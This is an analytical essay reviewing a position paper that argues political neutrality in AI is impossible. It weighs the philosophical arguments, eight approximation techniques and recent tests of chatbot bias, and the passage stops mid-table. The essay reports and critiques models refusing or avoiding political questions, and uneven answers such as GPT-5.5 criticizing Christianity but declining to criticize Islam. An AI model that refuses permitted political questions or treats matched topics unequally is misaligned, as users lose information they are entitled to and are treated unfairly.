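# Why political neutrality in AI is impossible, and how to approximate it

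## The argument that neutrality is impossible

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then adjusts it, usually by training it toward answers that people rate highly. These models tend to have political leanings, which most studies find to be liberal. People use them to summarize political news and check dubious stories, so many critics want developers to make them neutral.

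In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no developer can meet that demand, and that developers should aim instead for partial substitutes, which the paper calls approximations. The twelve authors come from statistics, computer science, communication and political science. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2025 and presented it as a talk on July 16 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It is a position paper, but it also includes a small test of existing models. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), followed on September 10. Its examples of the problem include the chatbot Grok identifying as "MechaHitler" and Google's Gemini drawing female popes.

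Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They start from two rules written for governments. One comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who says neutrality may mean that the state does nothing *intended* to favor one comprehensive doctrine (roughly, a whole view of how to live) over another. The other is the First Amendment's ban on restricting speech because of the views it expresses. They hold that these principles also apply to private companies, which is a bigger assumption than it looks. Much of the difficulty arises because Rawls's formulation concerns intentions, while several of their arguments concern effects.

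### The theoretical arguments

Fisher and colleagues' broadest claim is that nobody can discuss a political topic without taking some position. This is true of positions on how to discuss the topic. A chatbot that answers a question about legal abortion has to treat the matter as open or settled, choose which arguments to mention and put one of them first. But getting from those choices to a position on abortion itself takes a further argument, which they do not supply. They have shown that nobody can be neutral about everything at once, but people who ask for a neutral chatbot are generally asking for less than that.

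People who argue that neutrality is impossible also point out that the center is a political position. Moderates have views too, so a chatbot that gives the moderate answer to everything is taking their side. This shows that centrism isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that a chatbot takes a side when it sets out the cases made by the left, the right and moderates and endorses none of them.

For a related argument, they cite Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), which gives a small numerical example. Suppose people want different amounts of one measurable good. A wants −4 and B wants 6, so a state that supplies 1 is five units away from each. Then C arrives, wanting exactly 1. Supplying 1 now gives C exactly what C wants, and no number is equally far from all three. Iwasa concludes that with many people the chance of finding a neutral value is almost zero. On a single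 line, the chance is exactly zero once three people want three different amounts, because at most two points on a line can be the same distance from a given point.

Iwasa adds that the state could get closer to neutrality by supplying something absurd that nobody wants, such as 1000. Whether this is closer depends on how one measures neutrality. At 1000, the three people are 1004, 999 and 994 units from their wishes. The ratios between these distances are nearly equal to one, but the gap between the best-off and the worst-off has doubled from 5 units to 10.

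This argument applies only partly to a chatbot. Iwasa has in mind a government that must choose one policy and divide something scarce, whereas a chatbot can describe three tax rates without choosing one. Its answers still have limited space, and one option has to come first, but a developer can rotate the order and give each option about the same length.

Fisher and colleagues also say that inaction favors the stronger side. Iwasa illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two quarreling children appeal to their father. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. Similarly, a chatbot might decline to discuss a topic on which one side already dominates the news. The argument is sound as a reason not to assume that silence is neutral. But if silence helps the stronger side by some amount, then presumably some amount of help to the weaker side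 would cancel it, and that help would be neutral in its effects. The argument therefore rules out silence as a route to neutrality, but not other routes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who made Montefiore's example well known in this debate, drew a different lesson from it. Iwasa reports that Raz thought the father could be perfectly neutral and still unfair to the weaker child.

Neutrality does rest on values such as tolerance and civility, as critics charge, and at least some of its defenders admit this. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that a state adopts in some area for reasons that are not themselves neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral even though its reason is partial. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* recounts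 Charles Larmore's similar reading of Mill, in which Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life but their justification, an ideal of individuality, is not.

The charge does show that neutrality cannot satisfy everyone. Someone who thinks nobody should air heresies will not accept an even-handed account of one as neutral. Iwasa, following the legal scholar Michael Perry, is right that no justification of neutral politics will itself be neutral between all conceptions of politics, including theocratic and Stalinist ones. Patten openly accepts this limit, holding that the state owes no neutrality to outlooks that would deny other people their self-determination.

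The remaining theoretical arguments are about what anyone can know. Fisher and colleagues argue that the core problem is subjectivity, because what one group perceives as neutral, another sees as biased. They add that evaluating neutrality is often theoretically impossible, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. If all of this is right, nobody could prove that a chatbot is neutral, but it might still be neutral. The Stanford HAI brief makes the milder claim that intent and impact are "hard to measure". Even that seems a little too pessimistic for chatbots. A developer can put the same question to a model thousands of times, and researchers can run experiments on how the answers affect people's opinions, while nobody can do either with an act of parliament.

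### The technical arguments

The text under the heading "Political Neutrality in AI Is Technically Impossible" is more guarded than the heading itself. Fisher and colleagues write that "some argue" neutrality is "currently" out of reach, and they end by calling the complete removal of bias an unsolved research challenge, which is a claim about difficulty rather than impossibility.

They give the familiar reasons that training text comes from people with political views, and so do the ratings that developers use to adjust a model afterwards. The resulting bias is usually unintended, though sometimes it is deliberate. But biased data does not guarantee a biased model, because a developer can correct for it, and Fisher and colleagues grant that recent methods have reduced bias along specific dimensions. It is harder to decide when to stop correcting, because that requires a standard of zero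 bias. The point about data therefore adds less to the theoretical arguments than it seems to, since those were already about whether such a standard exists.

They also point to randomness. A model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still favor one side in a given reply. This is a problem for anyone who promises neutrality in every answer. But as an argument that neutrality is impossible, it is self-defeating, because it assumes that a model could be neutral on average.

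### Which neutrality the arguments defeat

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a neutral state would be neutral *in*. Patten classifies the possible answers, which with some adjustment also apply to AI developers.

| Kind of neutrality | A state breaks it when | A chatbot developer would break it when |
|---|---|---|
| Of aim | it adopts a policy in order to make one view of the good life more or less successful | it trains the model in order to win users over to a cause |
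| Of justification | its basic reason for a policy is that one such view is better or worse | it shapes the answers because it thinks one side is right |
| Of effects | its policy makes one view more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and nothing offsets this | the answers move opinion toward one side |
| Of treatment | its policies accommodate some views more than others | the model gives one side more help than the other |

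Aim and justification are both forms of neutrality of intent. The impossibility arguments are strongest against neutrality of effects. Patten observes that almost no policy is neutral in this sense. Even basic liberties disadvantage dull and unpopular ways of living, which would keep more followers if people could not leave. Few philosophers still defend neutrality of effects, though Clarke (2014) does in *Consequential Neutrality Revivified*. Any relevant fact a chatbot states will help somebody's case, and nobody should expect the chatbot's effects to be exactly equal across every issue and user.

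The argument leaves neutrality of intent mostly intact. Nothing in the paper shows that developers can't avoid trying to promote a party. In a late section on alternative views, Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification "may be possible" for anyone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. This is a large concession, but good intentions are a weak guarantee of neutral results. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church simply because doing so will make the state more respected, with no opinion on whether the church's teachings are true. Their justification is neutral, but members of every other church still have a complaint. Similarly, a developer with no intention of favoring a party can release a model that leans left because its training text did.

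Patten developed neutrality of treatment to avoid both problems. It compares what each side receives, not how well each side then does. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if too few residents like cricket to ever play a game. A town that taxes one group's pastime at 15% and another's at 25% does not treat them alike, whatever its motives and whether or not anyone changes hobbies. To apply this standard to a chatbot, one could ask it for the best case for a wealth tax and the best case against, then compare whether it agrees to write each, how thorough each is and how many caveats it attaches. The theoretical arguments mostly don't apply to this kind of neutrality, because it doesn't require a neutral center, knowledge of motives or a forecast of consequences.

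Neutrality of treatment has weaknesses of its own. Patten raises the objection that a bystander who lets a bully thrash someone weaker is hardly impartial, and concedes that neutrality of treatment depends on a broader view of justice, one concerned with people's fair share of resources and not with how their lives turn out. Equal help is also harder to define for prose than for tax rates. It could mean equal length or equally good arguments, and one side may simply have better arguments.

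### Raz and the matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is impossible, but they also need the idea of partial neutrality to make sense. For this they cite Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The Stanford brief repeats the quotation to support its claim that approximation is both possible and essential. But Iwasa, whom Fisher and colleagues cite to show that neutrality is impossible, reads Raz as arguing that we can "neither achieve nor even approximate" neutrality.

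Both may be accurate. In Raz's main sense of the word, a person is neutral if they help or hinder the parties equally, and do so because the effect is equal. By that definition, departures from neutrality must vary in size, so sending one army ten rifles is a smaller departure than sending it ten thousand. The quoted phrase is most naturally read as meaning that actions can be more or less neutral. It does not follow that a government, let alone a software company, can work out how to become more neutral.

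Some evidence points the other way. Raz (1986), in *The morality of freedom*, titles the relevant part of the chapter "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", and "strict" leaves open whether a looser kind is possible. Iwasa may also attribute too much to Raz. One of the two arguments Iwasa credits to Raz appears in a quotation beginning "claims that", which suggests Raz was describing somebody's argument and not necessarily endorsing it.

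This is the argument that should worry Fisher and colleagues, whoever it belongs to. On this argument, whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline used, different baselines give conflicting answers, and there are no rational grounds for preferring one. Raz's example is Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Starting to sell it during the war would break neutrality as most people understand it. But if withholding help counts as hindering, not selling it would also break neutrality.

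Now suppose Uruguay sends half a shipment. This moves it further from neutrality if the baseline is its prewar trade, but closer if the baseline is an equal effect on the war. Similarly, suppose four-fifths of economists oppose a tariff, and a developer changes a chatbot so that it gives opponents half the space instead of four-fifths. The chatbot is now closer to neutrality if the baseline is equal space, but further from it if the baseline is expert opinion. Without an agreed baseline, the developer can't say whether the change made the chatbot a better approximation of neutrality. But a chatbot that writes a flattering poem about one candidate and refuses to write one about the opponent fails on nearly any baseline, and developers can reduce plenty of crude bias like this before they have to choose between baselines.

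Iwasa reports that Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, answered Raz in 1990 by arguing that countries at war plan around the allies and suppliers they can reasonably count on. Nobody was counting on Uruguay, so it hinders nobody by not selling. Iwasa replies that reasonable expectations vary with people's assumptions and so will not always identify the neutral act. This objection is fair, but it shows only that Sadurski's baseline sometimes fails.

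Their other disagreement matters more for AI. Raz distinguishes *comprehensive* neutrality, which means helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to their conflict, from *narrow* neutrality, which applies only to things they wouldn't want if there were no conflict. Continuing to sell food to one side violates only comprehensive neutrality, but selling it weapons violates narrow neutrality too. Raz held that conflicts between rival ideas of the good life involve the whole of life, so a state dealing with them must be comprehensively neutral. Sadurski replied that such conflicts can be divided into smaller ones. Better sports facilities would not compensate a would-be priest in a militantly atheist state, but the state can still be neutral about the specific things that becoming a priest requires. Iwasa objects that Sadurski never shows what this would look like, and that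 allowing the priesthood is not neutral toward people who want an atheist community.

On this point a chatbot is in an easier position than a state, because it does not distribute people's life chances and a question about rent control is a bounded dispute. Its position is harder in another respect. Raz also distinguishes neutrality about people's chances of living by the ideals they already hold from a more radical neutrality that extends to which ideals they are likely to adopt. Sadurski thought the radical version an impossible and unnecessary burden on liberals, but it is the version that bears on the usual worry about biased chatbots, which is that they will change what people believe.

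Raz is an odd thinker to cite in support of approximating neutrality, because he did not think a state should try to become more neutral, even if neutrality comes in degrees. Wall (2022), in *The liberal state should not be neutral*, presents him as a liberal who thought the state should actively promote good lives, and *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) describes him as rejecting neutrality as both impossible and undesirable.

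### Whether neutrality is desirable

Fisher and colleagues do mostly want AI to be more politically neutral. They say neutrality leaves people free to make up their own minds, and is a way to acknowledge that values conflict and to respect all viewpoints equally. They add that it makes sense because it is hard to know which view is best and reasonable people disagree, and that it has precedent in other institutions that serve the public, such as the media, universities and government.

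These reasons affect which kind of neutrality to pursue. Sadurski (1990), in *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion*, argues that people who disagree about what neutrality means usually disagree about why they want it. Someone who mainly cares about users' freedom to reach their own conclusions will worry about persuasion, and therefore about effects, while someone who mainly cares about equal respect may be satisfied with equal treatment.

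The reasons for neutrality may also be weaker for a company than for a state. Patten bases the case for state neutrality on fairness, using examples in which a government taxes everyone to pay for some people's tastes, and says this reason does not apply in the same way to private individuals. A user who dislikes one chatbot can also switch to another, though switching helps less if nearly all chatbots lean the same way, as Fisher and colleagues say they currently do.

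The paper lists several considerations against neutrality, which vary in quality. One is that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. No doubt they do, but treating this as a reason to supply such models is hard to reconcile with the paper's concern about manipulation. Users may also experience enforced neutrality as censorship, and an answer that covers every viewpoint may overwhelm them with information. The paper also cites companies' free speech rights, which the US Supreme Court has extended to decisions about moderating content. Those rights limit what a government may require of a developer, but they give the developer no reason to be partisan.

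The quality of information is the most serious item on the list. If one side's sources contain more falsehoods, a model that trusts both sides' sources equally will be less accurate than one that does not. Fisher and colleagues cite research suggesting that quality does differ in this way, and accept that pursuing neutrality may mean letting in misinformation. How much this matters depends on the question. Treating both answers alike obviously makes a model less accurate on whether a vaccine causes autism, but it reduces accuracy very little on whether the state should fund religious schools, because much of that disagreement would remain even if everyone had the facts right.

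## The eight approximations and what each gives up

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, then propose eight techniques that each achieve part of it, grouped into three levels. The *output level* is one system's answer to one question, the *system level* is one system's behavior across all its questions and users, and the *ecosystem level* is all the AI systems in use, taken together. The levels matter because a bias that is invisible at one can be obvious at another. If a chatbot refuses to praise any Republican but praises Democrats, no single refusal contains a political opinion, but the system is plainly biased.

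The paper gives each technique a short formula, where M is the system, x is the user's question and M(x) is the answer.

### Techniques for a single answer

The simplest technique is *refusal*, or M(x) = ∅, in which the model gives an answer with no content, such as "I cannot fulfill this request." Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they could extend this to political ones. They could also add an instruction to the system prompt or screen questions with a separate program, though such programs don't score political bias well. A refusal teaches the user nothing, which is usually just annoying but can be harmful, for example when members of a minority group ask about their legal rights.

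*Avoidance* means giving a related reply that doesn't answer the question. Asked what share of a budget should go to K-12 education, a model might reply that K-12 education serves students aged 5 to 18. The formula is dist(M(x), {y\*}) > k, where y\* is a direct answer, dist is the distance in meaning and k is a minimum that somebody has to choose. A distant reply confuses people, but a close one can imply a view. For example, telling the user that schools currently get 30% may sound like an endorsement of 30%. The formula also sets no maximum distance, so a completely unrelated reply would satisfy it.

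*Reasonable pluralism* means answering with all the reasonable viewpoints, so M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}, where m is the number of such viewpoints. A short example is "Republicans support this law, but Democrats don't." The difficulty is deciding which viewpoints are reasonable, a word that Rawls deliberately left vague. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define a similar idea, Overton pluralism, more precisely. They consider an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Because the second condition could admit a popular falsehood, they allow developers to impose further restrictions. They also suggest stating how much support each view has, to avoid making a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

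Pluralistic answers tend to be long, and users may find them overwhelming. The formula also covers only which viewpoints appear, not how well the model presents them, so three warm paragraphs for one side and a grudging sentence for the other would pass. Making a model's answers more varied doesn't guarantee pluralism either. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can produce many different answers and still miss positions that people hold.

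*Output transparency* allows a biased answer if it comes with a label. Formally, M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)}, where yᵢ is an answer with bias i and b(i) is a description of that bias. The paper's example is "Since you are a Democrat, you should support this law." Fisher and colleagues would also count subtle disclaimers, such as a note that the model can make mistakes. This seems too generous, since such a note doesn't describe any bias. Better labels are hard to produce. A model can examine its own answer for bias, but this may amplify the bias, and Fisher and colleagues knew of no classifier built to detect political bias. The main drawback is that the user is still exposed to the biased content.

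### Techniques for systems and for the market

*Uniform neutrality* means giving much the same answer regardless of who asks, and treating comparable political topics alike. Formally, M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where K and L are two sets of metadata (background facts about the user or the topic). Someone in Texas and someone in California who ask where to register to vote should both get an informative reply. If a model's answers about Obama are warm, its answers about Trump should be about as warm. The technique gives up personalization, so it is a poor fit for a user who wants help choosing a candidate.

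Replies joined by ≈ are hard to compare because they should be equally helpful, not identical. Texans and Californians, for example, register in different places. Comparing topics is harder still, because somebody must decide which topics are counterparts. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from such pairs and developed a method for training a model to handle both sides alike. They pair Obama with Reagan, not with Trump. They warn that a model can look consistent by hedging about everything, so they score helpfulness as well as tone.

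*Reflective neutrality* instead matches each user's own leaning. For every user U with bias j, it uses a model with bias j (∀Uⱼ, use Mⱼ). A liberal who asks about gun control hears the arguments for it, while a conservative hears the arguments against it. The name comes from therapists' practice of repeating a patient's thought back to stay neutral. The analogy is loose, because a chatbot supplies new arguments, while a therapist who repeats a thought adds nothing. Storing a model or a prompt for every user costs money, but the more serious drawback is that people see fewer opposing views.

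*System transparency* pairs a system Mᵢ with a description of its bias, B(i). A developer might publish the results of political bias tests, the system's standing instructions and the likely sources of its bias. Users could then pick a system that shares their outlook or one that challenges it. The bias itself remains, as it does when single answers are labelled.

*Neutrality through diversity* is the only technique at the ecosystem level. It seeks balance across many systems with different biases instead of within each one. The formula is Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k, meaning that the variance of the systems' answers to a question exceeds some threshold k. The technique is modeled on the press and draws on the idea of a marketplace of ideas, which comes from Justice Holmes's 1919 dissent in *Abrams v. United States*. Users may struggle with contradictory answers, supporters of some viewpoints may lack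 the money to build a system, and some new systems may spread misinformation. Users also need to know which way each system leans, so the technique depends on transparency.

### The comparison

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on five criteria. *Utility* means giving users helpful information they can act on, and *safety* means avoiding harm to them and others. *Clarity* means being transparent and easy to interpret. *Fairness* means treating all viewpoints impartially, and *user agency* means users have control and the freedom to get the information they choose.

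| Technique | Utility | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Avoidance | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Reasonable pluralism | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Output transparency | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Uniform neutrality | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Reflective neutrality | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| System transparency | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Neutrality through diversity | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

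These ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements. The ratings for safety and user agency are exact opposites in all eight rows. Either no technique can both protect users and leave them in control, or the two columns record the same judgment twice.

Uniform neutrality gets four ticks, and every other technique gets three. But a chatbot that urged every user to vote for the same party would treat all its users alike. Only the requirement to treat comparable topics alike rules this out, and someone has to choose which topics to pair. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform system can still give biased answers. They also count political influence as a safety harm, so it's unclear why they give the technique a tick for safety.

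### Whether disclosed bias is a kind of neutrality

In an appendix, Fisher and colleagues describe fairness as the benchmark for how close a model's behavior comes to true neutrality. Three of the eight approximations (output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency) fail this benchmark, so by the paper's own standard they don't approximate neutrality.

The authors may have noticed the problem. The February 2025 draft described the techniques as methods that "foster impartiality, bringing systems closer to neutrality". In the same place, a later version says only that they "promote aspects of neutrality", although its introduction still says they bring us closer to neutrality in varying degrees.

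If neutrality matters because it lets people make up their own minds, the two transparency techniques may serve that purpose by disclosing bias, much as readers can handle a newspaper that is open about its politics. This defense works only if disclosure weakens the bias's influence. Fisher and colleagues say it may not, citing an earlier experiment by an overlapping team. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were swayed about as much as people who didn't. But nobody in that experiment saw a label disclosing the bias, and the comparison was correlational, with few participants.

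Newer evidence is more encouraging about some labels. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved them by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with or without an "AI-generated" label. When the label also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. So disclosure can remove about half of the effect, but it may do nothing if it is vague. An accidental lean is harder to disclose because there are no instructions to show.

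Halving a bias's influence is worthwhile, and a good label that does so brings a system closer to neutrality of effects. It doesn't make the treatment impartial, because the answer still favors one side. Transparency seems to make bias tolerable, so developers should probably use it alongside other techniques rather than in place of them.

Reflective neutrality has a somewhat better claim to being neutral, because it treats users alike by giving each one a chatbot that takes their side. But the paper defines neutrality as not favoring some viewpoints over others, and within each conversation the model favors the user's viewpoint.

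### Choosing a technique

Each technique gives something up, so a developer has to decide which to use when. For the output level, Fisher and colleagues sketch a *static process*, such as a decision tree, in which the developer fixes the rules in advance.

The first distinction in the tree is whether the user wants information or an opinion, and a user who asks "Where can I vote?" wants information. The second is whether the facts are contested. They aren't, so the model needs no approximation and should simply answer.

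"What are your opinions on gun control?" takes more steps to classify. The user wants an opinion, so the next step is to check whether the request forces a viewpoint on the model, which it does not. Gun control has several commonly debated positions, few enough for a balanced overview, so the tree ends at reasonable pluralism.

Small changes to the question lead to different responses. If the user tells the model to respond as a Republican, the request forces a viewpoint, so the tree ends at output transparency. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the model should avoid it. "Should we have slavery?" gets a direct answer because it is not a matter of real debate. For contested facts, the tree also distinguishes good-faith questions from bad-faith ones. Someone who asks for the arguments for and against a conspiracy theory gets both, while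 someone who asks how much longer "they" can keep it secret gets a refusal, which seems unlikely to reassure that person.

Anyone can inspect a published tree, but most of the political judgment has moved into its questions. Fisher and colleagues admit that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is a hard case, because people interpret the tree's questions differently. Their appendix lists climate change as an example of a contested fact. A developer who followed it would steer a sincere user toward a survey of viewpoints, even though the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. A developer who classed the question as settled would have the model just say yes.

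The alternative is a *dynamic process*, which relies on people's choices. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model toward answers that people prefer. A dynamic process handles unforeseen questions better and can adapt to users' preferences, but it is harder to interpret, expensive to run and vulnerable to majority bias. If 70% of the people choosing lean one way, the model will probably learn to lean that way too.

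According to the paper, human raters are biased and people prefer models that reinforce their views, so a process that gives users what they choose might drift toward reflective neutrality, whatever the developer intended. Stanford HAI's brief leaves the question of which approximations users value to future research.

### Where the definitions conflict

Some of the techniques exclude each other. Suppose a liberal and a conservative ask the same question about gun control. Uniform neutrality requires roughly the same answer for both, while reflective neutrality requires a liberal answer for one and a conservative answer for the other. No system can do both unless its users all agree or their politics make no difference to the question. Refusal and pluralism also conflict on any given question, but a developer can refuse some questions and answer others.

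The definition of neutrality through diversity has a different flaw. It relies on variance, which doesn't measure balance. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), four systems with answers at −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25. If every system moves half a point to the left, to −1, −1, 0 and 0, the variance is still 0.25, but the average is −0.5 and no system is right of center.

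Replacing variance with another measure of spread wouldn't help, since moving every system by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Variance is highest when half of the systems are at each extreme, which leaves no moderates. The formula also gives every system equal weight, so a right-wing chatbot that nobody uses adds as much diversity as one with a hundred million users. Requiring the average to be near zero would require someone to decide where zero is, and the paper's theoretical argument was that the political spectrum has no neutral point.

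These problems follow from the formulas and don't come from any published critique of the paper. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), however, defends living with such conflicts. It discusses cases where several measures are meant to capture one ideal, such as fairness, but no model can satisfy them all except in trivial cases. It calls this *intra-concept inconsistency*, gives political neutrality as an example, and recommends keeping all the measures.

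Dai and Xiao give three reasons for keeping several measures. First, each measure expresses what some group of people means by the ideal, so dropping it leaves those people out. Second, concepts like neutrality have no single defining feature. Different intelligence tests capture different parts of what people mean by intelligence, and Dai and Xiao say that refusal, avoidance and reflective neutrality each capture part of neutrality in the same way. Third, a model trained on several conflicting measures has less opportunity to game any one of them.

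To handle these conflicts, they recommend setting tolerances. They cite work on fairness in which researchers accepted a small disparity instead of demanding zero, and found many models that roughly satisfied measures that are incompatible in theory.

This is good advice for evaluation. A developer who reports how a model does on all eight techniques tells people more than one who reports a single score. (Dai and Xiao do overstate how much of this anyone has done. They write that refusal achieved "100% safety scores", but Fisher and colleagues rated safety only with a tick or a cross, and the figure appears to be the rate at which GPT-4o refused 30 harmful questions.)

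It works less well as advice on what to build, because uniform and reflective neutrality still conflict when small tolerances are allowed. Suppose two users are a distance d apart on the scale above. Let the two answers differ by at most ε, and let each answer miss its user's own position by at most δ. Both conditions can hold only if ε + 2δ ≥ d. For users at −0.8 and 0.8, d is 1.6. If the answers may differ by only 0.2, then δ must be at least 0.7, so the liberal gets an answer at −0.1 and the conservative one at 0.1, which is close to uniform neutrality. The developer still has to choose, as Dai and Xiao partly concede when they agree that one should pick the measure that best suits the task.

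### A label and a more varied market

Fisher and colleagues also make two practical proposals. The first is a *Political Nutrition Label*, a form of system transparency modeled on food labels. It would show a system's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social views or attitudes toward the establishment. It could also describe the training data and the makeup of the teams that built and tested the system. Each country and language would have its own label, since a model's biases can differ between them. Their mock-up, for American users in English, shows a liberal bias on some measures.

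Their main worry is who would set the criteria, which they recognize is a political decision. A government could make labels compulsory, as the US does for food, but a ruling party could then demand a line showing how much each model supports the current leader. They suggest neutral civil society organizations as an alternative, while noting that these have little money and usually depend on voluntary cooperation. If neutrality is impossible, such organizations may also be hard to find. The comparison with food makes the label seem somewhat more objective than it is, because a left-right scale needs a midpoint, and people don't agree on one the way they agree on what a gram of sugar is.

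The second proposal is to encourage a wider range of political viewpoints among AI systems. Companies could adopt a voluntary code of conduct, like those in journalism and scientific research. Fisher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a few large companies hold most of the power and their incentives may not match the public's. Governments could add rules that promote competition and transparency, and the paper cites the EU AI Act and a California law on disclosing training data. But badly drafted rules could reduce competition or violate companies' right to free speech.

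Disclosure rules like these would help users see which way each system leans, but they wouldn't create any conservative or socialist chatbots. The authors also praise government policies as "impartial frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with their fear that a ruling party would rig the label.

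## How the approximations fare in tests

### What models did in early 2025

Fisher and colleagues ran a small experiment on which output-level techniques chatbots already use. They tested ten models, four of which appear in the main text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. The paper mentions five other models in one place and six in another, but the full results cover six. For each set of questions, they chose the response they considered best, usually by following their decision tree, and counted how often each model gave it. These are the results for four of the sets.

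| Questions | Number | Desired response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote | 44 | Direct answer | 88.6% | 93.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Universal rights | 48 | Direct answer | 64.6% | 8.3% | 64.6% | 20.8% |
| Harmful requests | 30 | Refusal | 100% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 16.7% |
| Political opinions | 150 | Reasonable pluralism | 99.3% | 98.0% | 91.9% | 69.1% |

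GPT-4o did best overall, but it also graded every answer, including its own, labelling each as one of the four techniques, a direct neutral answer or a biased one. Two people checked 15 answers from each set and agreed with its labels 75% of the time on average. Agreement was 93% for the voting questions but only 50% for universal rights, so Claude's very low score on universal rights is based on the labels they disputed most.

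The percentages also rest on fewer cases than there were prompts. The models answered each of the 150 opinion questions in 20 wordings, which makes 3,000 prompts. But the published figures are consistent with one result per question, since 99.3% is 148 out of 149. Some sets of questions were small. GPT-4o gave a pluralistic answer to 82.4% of good-faith questions about conspiracy theories, which is 14 out of 17, and its lead over Claude on harmful requests is two questions.

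R1's failure to refuse 83% of harmful requests is less alarming than it sounds, because most of those responses were avoidance, which made up 67% of all its responses. Llama failed to refuse 30%, and those responses were also mostly avoidance. Claude's habit of giving several viewpoints on universal rights is a fault only if those rights are beyond dispute. The questions came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes rights to medical care and paid holidays, and Americans argue about those.

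Most of the models did not apply the tree's distinction between good and bad faith. None of the ten refused any bad-faith question about a conspiracy theory, though R1 avoided most of them. GPT-4o gave exactly the same mix of responses to these questions as to their good-faith versions.

The scores for output transparency are high but don't mean much. When the prompt told the models to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, GPT-4o passed 83.9% of the time and Claude every time. To pass, a model only had to mention the viewpoint it was using, which the user had just given it.

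The experiment therefore measures how closely the outputs of older models followed one team's preferences. Its most striking result, near-universal pluralism on political opinions, shows only that the answers included several viewpoints.

### Balance in thirty words

A Washington Post test in June 2026 produced very different results. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and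 both sides in 57%. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

Critics objected first to the word limit, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for such short answers and presenting several views takes space. They have a point, as the left-only share fell to about a third when one critic reran the questions on OpenAI's model without any of the Post's instructions. But the limit can't fully explain the results, because Gemini fit both sides into 30 words. A tight limit also shows which argument a model keeps when it has to drop one, and this matters wherever AI summaries are short.

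Another objection is that some questions treated a fringe position as the conservative one. The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, an idea few Republicans favor. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the scoring counted this as balance. A model can therefore raise its score by offering an argument for a view that almost nobody holds.

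The scoring could also miss bias, because a model that described both sides and then always recommended the left-wing policy would get a perfect score. In the same critic's rerun, AI judges found that most of the OpenAI model's answers still leaned left to some degree, even when they covered both sides. So the Post probably exaggerated how often people get one-sided answers, but counting two-sided answers would understate the remaining bias.

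### Bias that appears only in pairs

Phan and colleagues look for this subtler kind of bias by comparing a model's answers on matched left- and right-coded topics. When asked to criticize Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, from colonialism to moral hypocrisy. It declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion when asked to criticize Islam, then offered a more careful critique of particular laws and movements. Either answer is defensible alone, and neither endorses a party, but the difference between them shows bias.

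The first measure is *Sentiment Consistency*. An AI judge reads both answers in a pair and looks for differences in tone and framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and uneven skepticism. It grades the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For the second measure, *Helpfulness Consistency*, a judge grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Each score is an average, and higher is better.

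| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
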